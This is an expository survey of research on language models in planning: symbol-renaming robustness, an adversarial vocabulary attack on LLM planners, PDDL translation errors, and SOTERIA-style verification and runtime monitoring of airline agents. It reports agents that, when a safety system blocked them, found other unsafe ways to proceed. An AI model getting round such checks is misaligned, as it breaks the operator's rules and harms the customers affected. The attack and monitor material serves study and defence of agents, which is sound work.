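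In the test with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems, down from 245, a loss of 6%. GPT-5 lost 26%, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%, and GPT-4.1 lost all 20 problems it had solved.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the renamed domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. Its results there may partly reflect solutions from its training data. But it never identified the other four, and its total fell by seven problems in each group after the renaming. Familiarity with the recognized domains is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it did so well.

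Some names may confuse a language model more than random strings do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find such names. The small model proposed a new vocabulary for a task, and another model tried to plan with it. The small model received a reward when the plan failed, and a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A separate solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

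The table shows the percentage of problems solved when a model had to write the whole plan at once:

| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Attack vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, unlocking a door | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, going to an object | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| o4-mini, unlocking a door | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| o4-mini, going to an object | 100 | 94 | 60 |
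| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92 | 44 | 40 |

Obadinma and Zhu summarize the effect as a drop of over 70%, but only some combinations of task and method show a drop that large. The largest was from 98% to 3%, for DeepSeek-R1 with a method that turns the door task into an optimization problem. The same model still solved 92% when it chose one action at a time in the task of going to an object.

The attack did not remove the information the models needed. When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each new name stood for, it got most right, and it planned well with its own translations. A checker's feedback also helped, raising the share of Blocksworld problems DeepSeek-R1 solved in the attack vocabulary from 33% to 76% with up to three attempts.

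These tasks were easy and described in ordinary language, and the models were much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same DeepSeek model's performance fell far more than Gemini's when Corrêa and colleagues used random strings. So the attack shows that a bad vocabulary can do much more harm than a random one, but it doesn't show how much it would harm the strongest models.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) measured a smaller effect in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. On Blocksworld problems that need at most 12 steps, renaming every predicate reduced the share of valid plans from 67.5% to 40.0%. They limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro used much more reasoning on renamed problems than on the originals, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

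When a validator rejects invalid plans, an attacker who controls the names in a planning problem can stop the agent from finding a plan but can't make it carry out an invalid one. The operator can also replace every name with a neutral one before the model sees the problem and restore the originals afterwards. This removes the attacker's wording, but the model then has to cope with meaningless names.

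### One action at a time

Instead of writing a complete plan, a language model can choose one action, see the resulting state and then choose the next. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, built a tool for this. A model can use it to list the possible actions, carry one out in simulation, look at the state or start again. They tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, on 102 Blocksworld problems with three minutes for each:

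| Method | Problems solved | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 | 85.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one action at a time | 68 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, whole plans | 65 | 63.7 |

The model that wrote whole plans could also retry after a failure, but it received no feedback on what had gone wrong. Even so, with the simulator the model solved only three more problems, and it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so a difference of three could be due to chance.

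They suggest that the simulator's feedback was too weak. The model can learn from it that an action is possible, but not whether the action brings the goal closer. A failed test is more helpful to a programmer because it points to a particular fault. One way to check this explanation would be to add a planner's estimate of the distance to the goal after each step.

Göbel and colleagues also noticed that the model's plans were often shorter than those of a planner designed to improve its plans over time. They suggested that the model may have been remembering solutions, since Blocksworld is common in its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved problems in domains it did not recognize, which is evidence against this explanation for the strongest models. The test of Haiku is weak evidence about those models in general, but it is a realistic example of what a cheap model can do in three minutes.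 The two methods with Haiku solved five of the 15 problems on which Fast Downward ran out of time.

A bad choice in a simulator only wastes time, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ended the test whenever an agent tried an impossible action. They tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on 50 tasks. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting step by step. Acting step by step didn't make the tasks harder, because the agents could have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. Most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold, and agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Checking the whole plan before the first action would have caught these errors before they ended the test.

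### Writing the heuristic instead of the plan

A language model can also write part of the planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models for short Python programs that estimate how many actions remain before the goal. For each domain, they requested 25 programs, tried them on training problems and kept the best one. Pyperplan, a simple teaching planner, then used that program to decide which state to explore next.

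The program that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Blocksworld checks every block mentioned in the goal. If the block is in the wrong place, the program adds 1 to its estimate, plus 2 for each block on top. R1's program for Spanner assigns the nearest available spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough. The penalty makes the search avoid plans that walk past a needed spanner.

With these programs, Pyperplan solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 using FF's heuristic. Fast Downward, which is written in a much faster programming language, solved 324 with the best of six standard heuristics. In the slides for their conference talk, Corrêa and colleagues report that language models writing plans directly solved at most 202. Generating all 200 of DeepSeek R1's programs cost about $6, and solving further problems in the same domains requires no language model.

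About one in twelve of the programs crashed on every training problem. In Floortile, even the selected program solved only four problems, compared with ten for FF's heuristic. But no heuristic can make Pyperplan return an invalid plan, because Pyperplan itself works out which actions are possible, calculates the next state and tests the goal. A program that returned random numbers would only slow the search. An infinite estimate is riskier, because the planner may discard that state and miss the only plan. The instructions to the models therefore included a reminder that every solvable state needs a finite estimate.

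### Writing the search code

Pyperplan gets its rules from a PDDL file, but many tasks don't come with one. A language model can write that file, or it can write the rules directly as code. An ordinary search needs only a successor function, which lists the states one action away, and a goal test. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Michael Katz and colleagues had language models write both. If both functions are correct and the search is exhaustive, the search is sound and complete, like a classical planner.

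An error in a successor function is more serious than a bad heuristic. Suppose the car starts in Paris with a full tank, enough for two trips, and a model writes a successor function that doesn't lower the fuel level after each drive. A search for a route to Madrid will then return three drives, through Berlin and Rome, even though the car would run out of fuel in Rome. If there is also a correct PDDL description, VAL will reject this plan at the third drive.

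If the function instead leaves out the road from Berlin to Rome, a search for a route to Rome will try everything it can and then wrongly report that no plan exists. VAL can't catch this error because it has no plan to check. A validator built from the same code will repeat both errors if the successor function is the only description of the task.

*Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing the code once is still much better than calling a language model at every step of a search. Such calls are slow, so researchers who used them had to limit the depth and breadth of the search, which sacrificed soundness and completeness. People can test and correct code, then reuse it for the next problem.

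Language models can also write a policy, a program that chooses the next action in any problem from a domain. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes did better at this kind of task when meaningless symbols replaced the usual names.

### When the answer is "no plan"

A validator can check a language model's plan, but not its claim that no plan exists. In the Blocksworld test by Göbel and colleagues, Haiku gave up on six problems because it judged them unsolvable. At least four of them were solvable, since the same model found valid plans for them when it wrote whole plans. Goebel and Zips saw o1 make similar claims.

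Models also make the opposite mistake of treating unsolvable tasks as solvable. Ten of the 50 tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used had no solution, and the models recognized this in only 8.9% of attempts. They usually kept trying or returned a plan that couldn't work.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation from tests of 11 small models. Larger size and longer reasoning made models better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly any better at judging whether a fact could ever become true. Following one sequence of actions carefully isn't enough for that last judgment, because a model has to consider every sequence.

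Stronger models may well be better at recognizing impossible goals. The study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook the planners counted only valid plans, so it doesn't measure this ability. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which wrote the most successful robot programs in the tests by Merler and colleagues. But even if a model is right 99% of the time, the user can't tell from the output alone which of its "no plan" answers are wrong.

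A model could support a "no plan" answer with a certificate like the one for the car that can't reach Madrid, and a checker could confirm it without anyone having to trust the model. But the model isn't guaranteed to find a certificate, or to find a plan when there is one. In a function-free problem, a systematic search that discards nothing will eventually find a plan or show that none exists, given enough time and memory. An operator can therefore accept a validated plan from any source, but should accept "no plan" only from a complete search or with a certificate confirmed by a checker.

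## Turning a request in ordinary language into a planning problem

A validator checks a plan against a PDDL description, so someone has to write that description first. Most people would rather write a sentence or two. A language model can translate their request into PDDL, and a classical planner can then search for a plan. The planner's guarantees apply to the translation, which may not match what the person meant.

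### A van with room for one crate

Suppose a shopkeeper writes: "Both crates are at the depot. Take crate 1 to the bakery and crate 2 to the café. The van only has room for one crate at a time."

A language model turns this into a problem with two crates and three places. At the start, the empty van and both crates are at the depot. The goal is at(crate1, bakery) and at(crate2, cafe). The language model also writes three action schemas:

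```
load(c, p)
  preconditions:  vanAt(p), at(c, p), vanEmpty
  delete:         at(c, p)
  add:            inVan(c)

drive(p, q)
  preconditions:  vanAt(p)
  delete:         vanAt(p)
  add:            vanAt(q)

unload(c, p)
  preconditions:  vanAt(p), inVan(c)
  delete:         inVan(c)
  add:            at(c, p), vanEmpty
```

This looks right at first, because loading requires an empty van. But load should also delete vanEmpty, and it doesn't. A planner returns this plan:

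```
1. load(crate1, depot)
2. load(crate2, depot)
3. drive(depot, bakery)
4. unload(crate1, bakery)
5. drive(bakery, cafe)
6. unload(crate2, cafe)
```

After step 1, the state contains both inVan(crate1) and vanEmpty, so the preconditions of step 2 hold. The PDDL has no syntax errors, the planner finds a plan, and VAL accepts it. A certificate could also prove that no plan has fewer than six actions. But the plan will fail at the depot because the second crate doesn't fit in the van.

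Restoring the missing delete effect forces the van to go back for the second crate, so the plan takes seven actions. An optimal planner using the faulty description will never return this plan, because the mistake allows a shorter one.

The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If load deleted vanEmpty but unload didn't add it back, the van could never take a second crate. The planner would report that no plan exists, giving someone a reason to look for the error. Running a planner therefore exposes many mistakes that make a task impossible, but few that make it too easy.

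### An expert writes the rules

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this combination of a language model and a classical planner. An expert writes the domain file once, including its action schemas. For each request, GPT-4 writes only the problem file, the planner Fast Downward finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into ordinary language. The faulty load schema would then be the expert's mistake, but the language model could still get the objects, the initial state or the goal wrong.

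Without one translated example from the same domain, the method solved none of the 140 test problems. In one problem about blocks, GPT-4, given no example, made up a predicate called "empty" and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. With an example, the method solved 90% of the Blocksworld problems, while GPT-4 solved at most 30% when it wrote the plans itself. In Floortile, where robots paint a tiled floor, the method still solved nothing. Liu and colleagues blame most failures on faulty problem files, such as ones that made the problem unsolvable by leaving the tiles disconnected.

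### Testing whether two descriptions mean the same

A planner can solve a problem description that has nothing to do with the request, so *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared each translation with a correct reference file. Comparing the text alone wouldn't work, because the same goal can be written in many ways.

Take three blocks, with b2 on top of b3 and b1 beside them on the table. The request is to turn the two-block tower upside down and leave b1 where it is. A full description of the goal has six facts:

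- b3 is on b2
- b2 is on the table
- b1 is on the table
- b3 has nothing on it
- b1 has nothing on it
- the robot's hand is empty

Three of these facts are enough: b3 is on b2, b1 is on the table, and b1 has nothing on it. The table is then the only possible place for b2, and the other facts follow. But if a language model also leaves out that b1 has nothing on it, b2 could be on b1. A planner might then build one tower of three blocks, which takes four actions, as many as the intended arrangement takes.

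To compare two problems, Planetarium's algorithm first adds to each goal all the facts that follow from it. It then represents each problem as a graph that links every atom to the objects in it, and checks whether the two graphs are the same apart from the objects' names.

Finding the implied facts is the hard part. To show that b2 must be on the table, a program has to rule out every plan that reaches the goal with b2 somewhere else, which is the same kind of problem as showing that a planning problem is unsolvable. Zuo and colleagues wrote fast procedures for their three domains, Blocksworld, Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) and a simplified Floortile, so a comparison takes about 12 milliseconds.

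GPT-4o received the domain file and a description of each problem. Of its translations, 96.1% were readable as PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the reference. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task. Some mismatches were fairly superficial. The models often added object types to domains that don't use them, probably because many online versions of those domains include types.

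These figures come from models that were already old by 2026, though they are often quoted as if current. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck in making agents safe. *Language Model Planners Do Not Scale, but Do Formalizers?* (2026) reports that a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, successfully translated all 200 of the paper's Blocksworld problems.

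### Adding one fact at a time

A language model can build the problem file in steps instead of writing it all at once. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste gave models separate tools for declaring an object, adding an initial fact, and adding a goal. Unified Planning, a software library for planning problems, stores the result and rejects any step that conflicts with the domain. For example, it would reject at(crate1), because "at" takes both a crate and a place.

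Two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, were tested on 2,550 problems, 850 each from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Qwen 3.5 matched the reference on all but six problems and GPT-OSS on all but 15, so accuracy was at least 98% in every domain. When the same models wrote the PDDL in one go, 7.1% and 5.5% of their files were wrong.

This tests the faithfulness of only the problem file, because the models received the correct domain. The requests were also unusually clear. Most came from templates in which each phrase corresponds closely to an atom, so the models seldom had to work out what a person might have meant.

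Saraiva and Kirste checked the resulting plans separately, using VAL and the reference files. Four of Qwen's six wrong descriptions still led to valid plans, as did three of GPT-OSS's 15. This can happen when the plan doesn't depend on the facts that are wrong.

Unified Planning can't detect a false statement that has the right form. If a language model wrongly writes that crate 1 starts at the café, the library will accept the statement because it has no access to the shopkeeper's request. Most of the remaining errors in the test were missing or invented facts about the initial state.

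### Writing the rules as well

Without an expert's domain file, the language model has to write the action schemas too. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen ways of doing this, using four open-weight models and four well-known domains. It uses VAL to check the plans against reference files, which measures whether a plan works under the correct rules but not whether the generated rules are correct.

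With only one call to the language model, writing PDDL was not clearly better or worse than writing the plan directly. In all eight comparisons on Blocksworld and Logistics, the best two-stage method beat both single-call methods. In the two-stage methods, the model either revised its draft using the planner's error messages or first wrote the description in a Python-like form. In three of four comparisons, revising one draft also beat writing two independent drafts and counting a success if either worked.

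PDDL had a clearer advantage on large problems. As the number of blocks rose from 10 to 50, the success rate of direct planning fell to zero, while the success rate of writing PDDL in a single attempt fell by no more than 20%. A planner does the extra searching, and the rules stay the same however many blocks there are.

One of the faulty descriptions in Kagitha and colleagues' examples has the same kind of error as the one with the van. A block is clear when another block can go on top of it, and picking up a block should delete the fact that it is clear. The generated action doesn't delete this fact, so with the usual stacking action, a block held by the robot could be placed on top of itself.

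*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model decide when to test and revise. The agent can edit PDDL files, check the syntax and run a planner. It can also ask a second language-model agent to compare the plan with the original request. This reviewer doesn't see the PDDL, so the formal version of a rule can't distract it from the request.

The agent receives a task description and the actions' names and parameters, but no predicates, preconditions or effects. A simulator scores the final plan by executing it under the correct rules. With the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent produced working plans for 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6%. The best earlier method for writing PDDL, adapted for this test, solved 45.3%, and direct planning solved 74.5%.

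| Domain | PDDLCoder | PDDLCoder without the reviewer | Best earlier PDDL method | Direct planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator (20 problems) | 18 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Hanoi (20) | 15 | 17 | 8 | 12 |
| Ring and Peg (30) | 28 | 12 | 10 | 29 |
| Satellite (36) | 34 | 26 | 16 | 20 |
| All 106 | 95 | 73 | 48 | 79 |

In Ring and Peg, a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description never mentions that a ring can't move while another ring is on top of it. Language models often left this rule out, so the resulting plans moved rings from the bottom of a stack. The reviewer helped in this domain mostly because it could spot such moves in the plan.

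In nine of the agent's 11 failures, the planner found a plan, but it didn't work in the simulator. Mistakes can also occur just before the simulation, when a language model converts each plan into the simulator's actions. In a separate test with correct plans, this step worked 98.1% of the time, so it probably caused only a few of the failures.

Laule and colleagues don't claim that the generated PDDL means the same as the reference, and a working plan doesn't prove that it does. In the van example, if the shopkeeper had only one crate to deliver, the faulty schemas would still produce a good plan, and the test would count it as a success.

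### Familiar puzzles and new ones

The PDDL for Blocksworld has been online for decades, and chatbots can often reproduce it without seeing the rules, so a language model that writes it correctly may have memorized it. The four domains used to test PDDLCoder were absent from the benchmark's training set, but Hanoi, Elevator and Satellite are well known. Only Ring and Peg was new, and direct planning solved one more problem than PDDLCoder on that domain.

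*ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues) uses 24 new handwritten domains to reduce this problem. Nine language models received descriptions of each domain and its predicates, and had to write the actions. For the 16 easier domains, the test generated up to 100 plans per problem from the model's version and from the reference, then checked whether each version's plans were valid in the other. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than running a single plan, although the two versions could still differ on a plan outside the sample.

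Nearly all of the stronger models' descriptions could be read as PDDL, but no model got more than five of the 16 domains right. In the eight hardest domains, which used a simpler version of the test, the most common fault was the same as in the van example: the generated rules accepted the reference's plans but also allowed plans that broke the reference's rules.

Some of the two thirds of descriptions that failed may still have been reasonable, because some prompts gave only a line about each action, or just its name and parameters, and the models had to guess conditions that a real user might have supplied. Also, none of the nine models was among the strongest available in 2026. Still, the contrast with the near-perfect results on Blocksworld suggests that familiar domains and detailed requests make translation look easier than it is.

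*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, found a similar gap in a larger comparison of three methods on about 100 domains. After up to three rounds of syntax corrections, 87% to 93% of the descriptions were readable on average. Agreement with the reference scored only 57 to 64 out of 100 for preconditions and 61 to 70 for effects.

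### Finding mistakes that the planner can't

Comparing the van's schemas with a reference file would show whether they are right, but anyone who had a reference file for every request wouldn't need a translator. References are more practical for the parts that stay the same from one request to the next. A delivery company can pay an expert to write and test the load, drive and unload schemas once, and use a language model only for each day's crates and addresses.

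Having an expert check every new domain is slow. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) cites a case where an expert needed 59 rounds to correct a single domain. An expert may also understand the request differently from the person who wrote it. A request to deal with some new books might mean putting them on any free shelf or sorting them by subject.

Huang and colleagues instead have several copies of a language model write a schema for each action, then try the different combinations. Ten versions of each of the van's three schemas would give 1,000 possible domains. A program removes versions whose meaning seems too far from the text, a planner discards domains that have no plan, and the program ranks the remaining plans for the user. They trained the first filter on schemas they had deliberately damaged, for example by removing a precondition or an effect, to make it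 sensitive to small errors.

Comparing candidates can also show which rules are uncertain. If nine versions of load delete vanEmpty and one doesn't, someone should ask the shopkeeper how many crates fit in the van. Agreement is less informative because all ten versions may contain the same mistake, especially if they come from the same language model or the request leaves out something important.

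The shopkeeper doesn't need to understand PDDL to notice that a plan begins by loading two crates into a van with room for one. Checking a plain-language version is therefore a quick and useful way to review a short plan. This is much harder with hundreds of steps, and it can't reveal errors in the problem description that don't affect the plan.

A language model can do some of this checking, as it did in Ring and Peg, but it isn't a reliable substitute for a person. In a second part of ALPSBench, models had to say whether an action contained an error. On average, they answered 83% of the questions about added conditions or effects correctly, but only 70.5% of those about missing ones. They also raised many false alarms, so an agent that acts on every warning may damage a correct description.

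Feedback from a planner can also make a description less accurate. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem in which the translation leaves out a connection between two places. The planner finds no plan, and its feedback leads the language model to add the connection. This correction is right in the benchmark because every test problem has a solution. In real life, the connection may be missing because the road is closed. An agent that keeps revising until a planner succeeds could add the connection anyway and return a plan that is valid for the revised description but impossible to carry out.

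A more direct test is to turn a sentence from the request into a forbidden state. The shopkeeper said that the van has room for one crate, so the operator can ask a planner to reach a state with both crates in the van. The planner can do this in two actions with the faulty schemas, but can prove it impossible with the correct ones. The test works well for rules that someone thinks to check, but nobody would have written one for Ring and Peg without first noticing the unstated rule about stacks.

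Carrying out a plan can expose unstated assumptions. After the first crate goes into the van, the faulty description still implies that the van is empty. If the driver or a sensor reports otherwise, a program can stop before the second loading action, much as Shakey's execution monitor compared the robot's world with its plan. A simulator can catch the error before the plan is carried out, provided that its rules don't come from the same mistaken translation. Testing several problems is important because a delivery with one crate would not expose this error.

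### Few tests include numbers

Most of these studies leave out arithmetic. Planetarium covers only basic STRIPS, the benchmark for PDDLCoder has no numeric variables, and ALPSBench leaves numeric planning for later extensions. Saraiva and Kirste describe their domains as classical and numerical toy problems, but the overall accuracy they report doesn't show how well the models translate numeric rules.

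Liu and colleagues did include distances in a demonstration where a household robot had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner found a route with a cost of 22, while GPT-4's own plan had a cost of 31. The distances affected which plans were better, but not which actions were allowed.

Errors in translating numeric conditions can be easy to miss. Suppose the van can carry "up to 500 kilos" and the translation requires the load to be less than 500. The two rules differ only when the load is exactly 500 kilos, so a test could run thousands of deliveries without finding the difference. A comparison like Planetarium's would also no longer be guaranteed to produce an answer if numbers had no limits. Its first step is to check whether any plan can reach the goal without a particular fact, and no program can decide that in every case when numbers are unlimited.

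## An airline agent whose rules need dates and amounts

Customer-service agents routinely work with dates and amounts. An airline passenger's right to cancel may depend on when they booked, and the refund depends on what they paid. An agent also has to start work before it knows these values, because they are in a database it hasn't queried yet.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a branching plan and a program tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. The main example is a passenger who wants to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may cancel only if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, and it must first check that they haven't taken any of the flights. The paper also uses a rule that the refund amount must come from the reservation record, but only as an illustration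 and not in its tests.

### The cancellation in function-free PDDL

A function-free action for the cancellation could look like this:

```
cancel(r)
  preconditions:  active(r), recent(r), unflown(r)
  delete:         active(r)
  add:            cancelled(r)
```

The atom recent(r) means the passenger booked reservation r at most 24 hours ago. A classical planner can't calculate this, but ordinary code can subtract the booking time from the current time and add recent(RES123) to the initial state if the difference is at most 24 hours. If the other two atoms also hold, the planner finds a one-step plan, and VAL accepts it.

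The plan is now only as reliable as that code. Suppose the database stores booking times in UTC and the code compares them with a clock in New York, which is four hours behind in May. A 26-hour-old booking will appear to be 22 hours old. VAL can't detect this error because the description contains only the atom. The atom can also go out of date while the passenger decides whether to cancel. A numeric planning language would at least put the number 24 in the description, where a reader could check it, but outside code would still have to supply the booking's age.

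Whether a planner can use the correct refund amount depends on when the amount is looked up. Suppose the passenger paid $347.20. If a program reads the record before planning starts, it can turn this amount into a named object for the planner to use in a refund action. Before the lookup, the correct amount is unknown. Listing every amount up to $10,000 in cents would take a million objects, and the planner would still have no basis for choosing the correct one.

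The cancellation has the same problem. What the agent should do after the lookup depends on the result, and a classical plan is a fixed list of actions with no "if". An agent can get around this by reading the record before it plans and replanning whenever it learns something new. That works well if a few lookups reveal everything that matters.

Booking a trip is harder. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, note that listing all the carriers, times and layovers would make the planning model very large, and that an agent has to query the booking system before it can choose a flight. Their PDDL planner chooses only the broad steps, such as booking a flight and then a hotel, and language-model agents choose the particular flight and hotel, so check-in times and the total budget can stay outside the PDDL model. A separate monitor checks for conflicts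 after each booking and triggers replanning if it finds one, but by then the agent may have booked the wrong flight.

### A plan with branches

In SOTERIA, a plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose points are stages of the work and whose arrows lead from one stage to the next. (He and colleagues call the stages "states", but they aren't complete descriptions of the world as in classical planning.) An arrow can carry out one action, such as a tool call, and can have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far.

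Here is their first plan for the cancellation, slightly simplified:

```
LOOKUP        resv = get_reservation(rid)             go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = hours_between(resv.booked, now)   go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                            go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                               go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel(rid, reason)                     go to DONE
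```

The variable hrs has no value until a tool returns one, so the same plan covers a booking that is two hours old or two hundred hours old. Outside code still does the subtraction, as in the PDDL version. But the 24-hour limit is now part of the plan, so a program can compare it with the policy.

A plan can also include smaller plans that the system has already verified. For a passenger who wants to cancel and get a refund, the language model only has to combine a cancellation sub-plan with a refund sub-plan. A plan can also leave a choice to a language model during execution. For example, a step might prompt the model to pick suitable flights, on the condition that each has enough seats. The system checks the condition when the answer arrives and prompts the model again if the answer fails.

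### Contracts for tools and rules for histories

Every tool has a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and its postcondition might be that it returns a confirmation number. Contracts are similar to the preconditions and effects of an action schema, except that they describe a tool's input and output values rather than atoms.

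Policy rules apply to the whole trace, which is the list of tool calls so far with their inputs and results. The rule about flights already taken becomes:

∀ c ∈ Cancel  ∃ f ∈ NoFlown:  f ≺ c,  f.rid = c.rid,  f.result = true

Every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call f to the flight-checking tool that returned "true" for the same reservation, meaning that the passenger hasn't taken any of the flights. The symbol ≺ means "happened before".

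The refund rule depends on where each value came from, so the verifier keeps a list, for every variable in the plan, of the tools whose results contributed to it. If the language model writes 347.20 into the plan itself, that list is empty and the rule fails, even if the figure is right. If the plan takes the fare from the reservation and multiplies it by ten, the rule holds, because the result still depends on the reservation. Preventing that would take a second rule about the size of the refund.

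### Why the verifier rejects the plan

SOTERIA translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny turns claims about a program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic theorem prover. SOTERIA asks for proofs of three things:

- Every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck. At CHECK_RULES, the two guards are hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24, so one of them always holds. If the second were hrs > 48, a 30-hour-old booking would have nowhere to go.
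- Every path through the plan satisfies every policy rule.

The cancellation plan fails the third test. The verifier keeps a log of calls for each tool that a rule mentions, and checks the logs at the end of each path:

1. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the agent cancels nothing. The log of cancellations is empty, so the rule about earlier flights holds.
2. On the path to DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry. The rule requires a matching earlier entry in the log of flight checks.
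3. The log of flight checks is empty because no stage calls that tool. Dafny reports that it can't prove the rule, and SOTERIA sends the language model a message naming the rule that failed.

The corrected plan adds a stage, CHECK_FLOWN, after LOOKUP. This stage calls the tool, but the rule also requires the answer to be "true", so the plan needs a guard that sends every other case to NOT_PERMITTED. Without the guard, Dafny couldn't rule out an answer of "false" and would reject the plan again.

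All of this happens before the agent calls any tool. VAL follows one sequence of actions from a known state, but Dafny has to cover every result that the contracts allow, including infinitely many possible ages for the booking. Dafny may not find a proof in the ten seconds SOTERIA gives it per stage, and plans can't contain loops, so SOTERIA may reject a plan that would have worked. The language model can retry up to eight times, after which the system continues with the best partly verified plan. Unlike a failed exhaustive search of a finite problem, eight failed attempts don't show that no acceptable plan exists.

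### Checking each call as it happens

A verified plan doesn't guarantee anything if the agent doesn't follow it. The language model carrying out the plan receives a flowchart of the remaining steps, but it can still call a different tool. The airline's booking system won't prevent this, because it carries out any cancellation it receives without checking the policy.

SOTERIA therefore has a runtime monitor, which checks every call before it goes through. Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace, finds no earlier flight check and blocks the cancellation with an explanation. The agent then calls the flight-checking tool, gets the answer "true" and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows. The monitor only has to compare actual values in a short list, so it doesn't need a theorem prover.

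Blocking unsafe actions can leave an agent unable to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. In SOTERIA, the flowchart gives a blocked agent a permitted way to continue.

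Some rules can't be enforced by blocking a call. For example, one rule for file tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor can't detect a violation when the file is written, only at the end, if the read is still missing. But the verifier can reject a plan before it runs if a path leaves out the read.

A stricter mode permits only the calls in a fully verified plan. If a passenger who is cancelling RES123 also asks about RES456, this mode blocks the second lookup, even though it is harmless and the normal mode allows it.

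### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, where a language model also plays the customer. They also used 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involves long jobs with files and other software. They compared SOTERIA with four alternatives. One gave the model the policy in ordinary language without safeguards. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each call, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked formal rules during execution.

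The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. The first figure in each pair is for the best of the four alternatives, and the second is for SOTERIA.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0, 60.0 | 20.2, 35.1 | 2.3, 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0, 62.0 | 38.6, 45.6 | 2.3, 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0, 70.0 | 31.6, 56.1 | 4.7, 9.3 |
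| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0, 88.0 | 46.5, 90.4 | 11.6, 18.6 |

Agents using SOTERIA followed the rules on 100% of tasks, while none of the alternatives exceeded 93% on any benchmark. SOTERIA also led in successful tasks, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

These figures count a completed task only if the agent broke no rules. Without that condition, SOTERIA's lead is smaller and sometimes disappears. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks with no safeguards and 18.6% with SOTERIA, although it broke rules in more than half of the tasks it completed without safeguards. SOTERIA's ten-point lead with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks is also uncertain. When He and colleagues repeated that test five times, with three planning retries instead of eight, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

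Low reasoning effort may explain much of the largest gain, which was for Opus 4.6 on retail tasks. He and colleagues set the models to low effort where they could, and Opus completed only 53.5% of retail tasks without safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports 91.9% at maximum effort. The two tests differ in other ways, and Anthropic's didn't apply SOTERIA's rules. Still, a user might get much of the improvement in completed tasks by letting the model think for longer.

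Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of its 50 airline tasks. He et al. used the newer τ²-bench, but Anthropic left that version's airline part out of its results because of loopholes in the policy.

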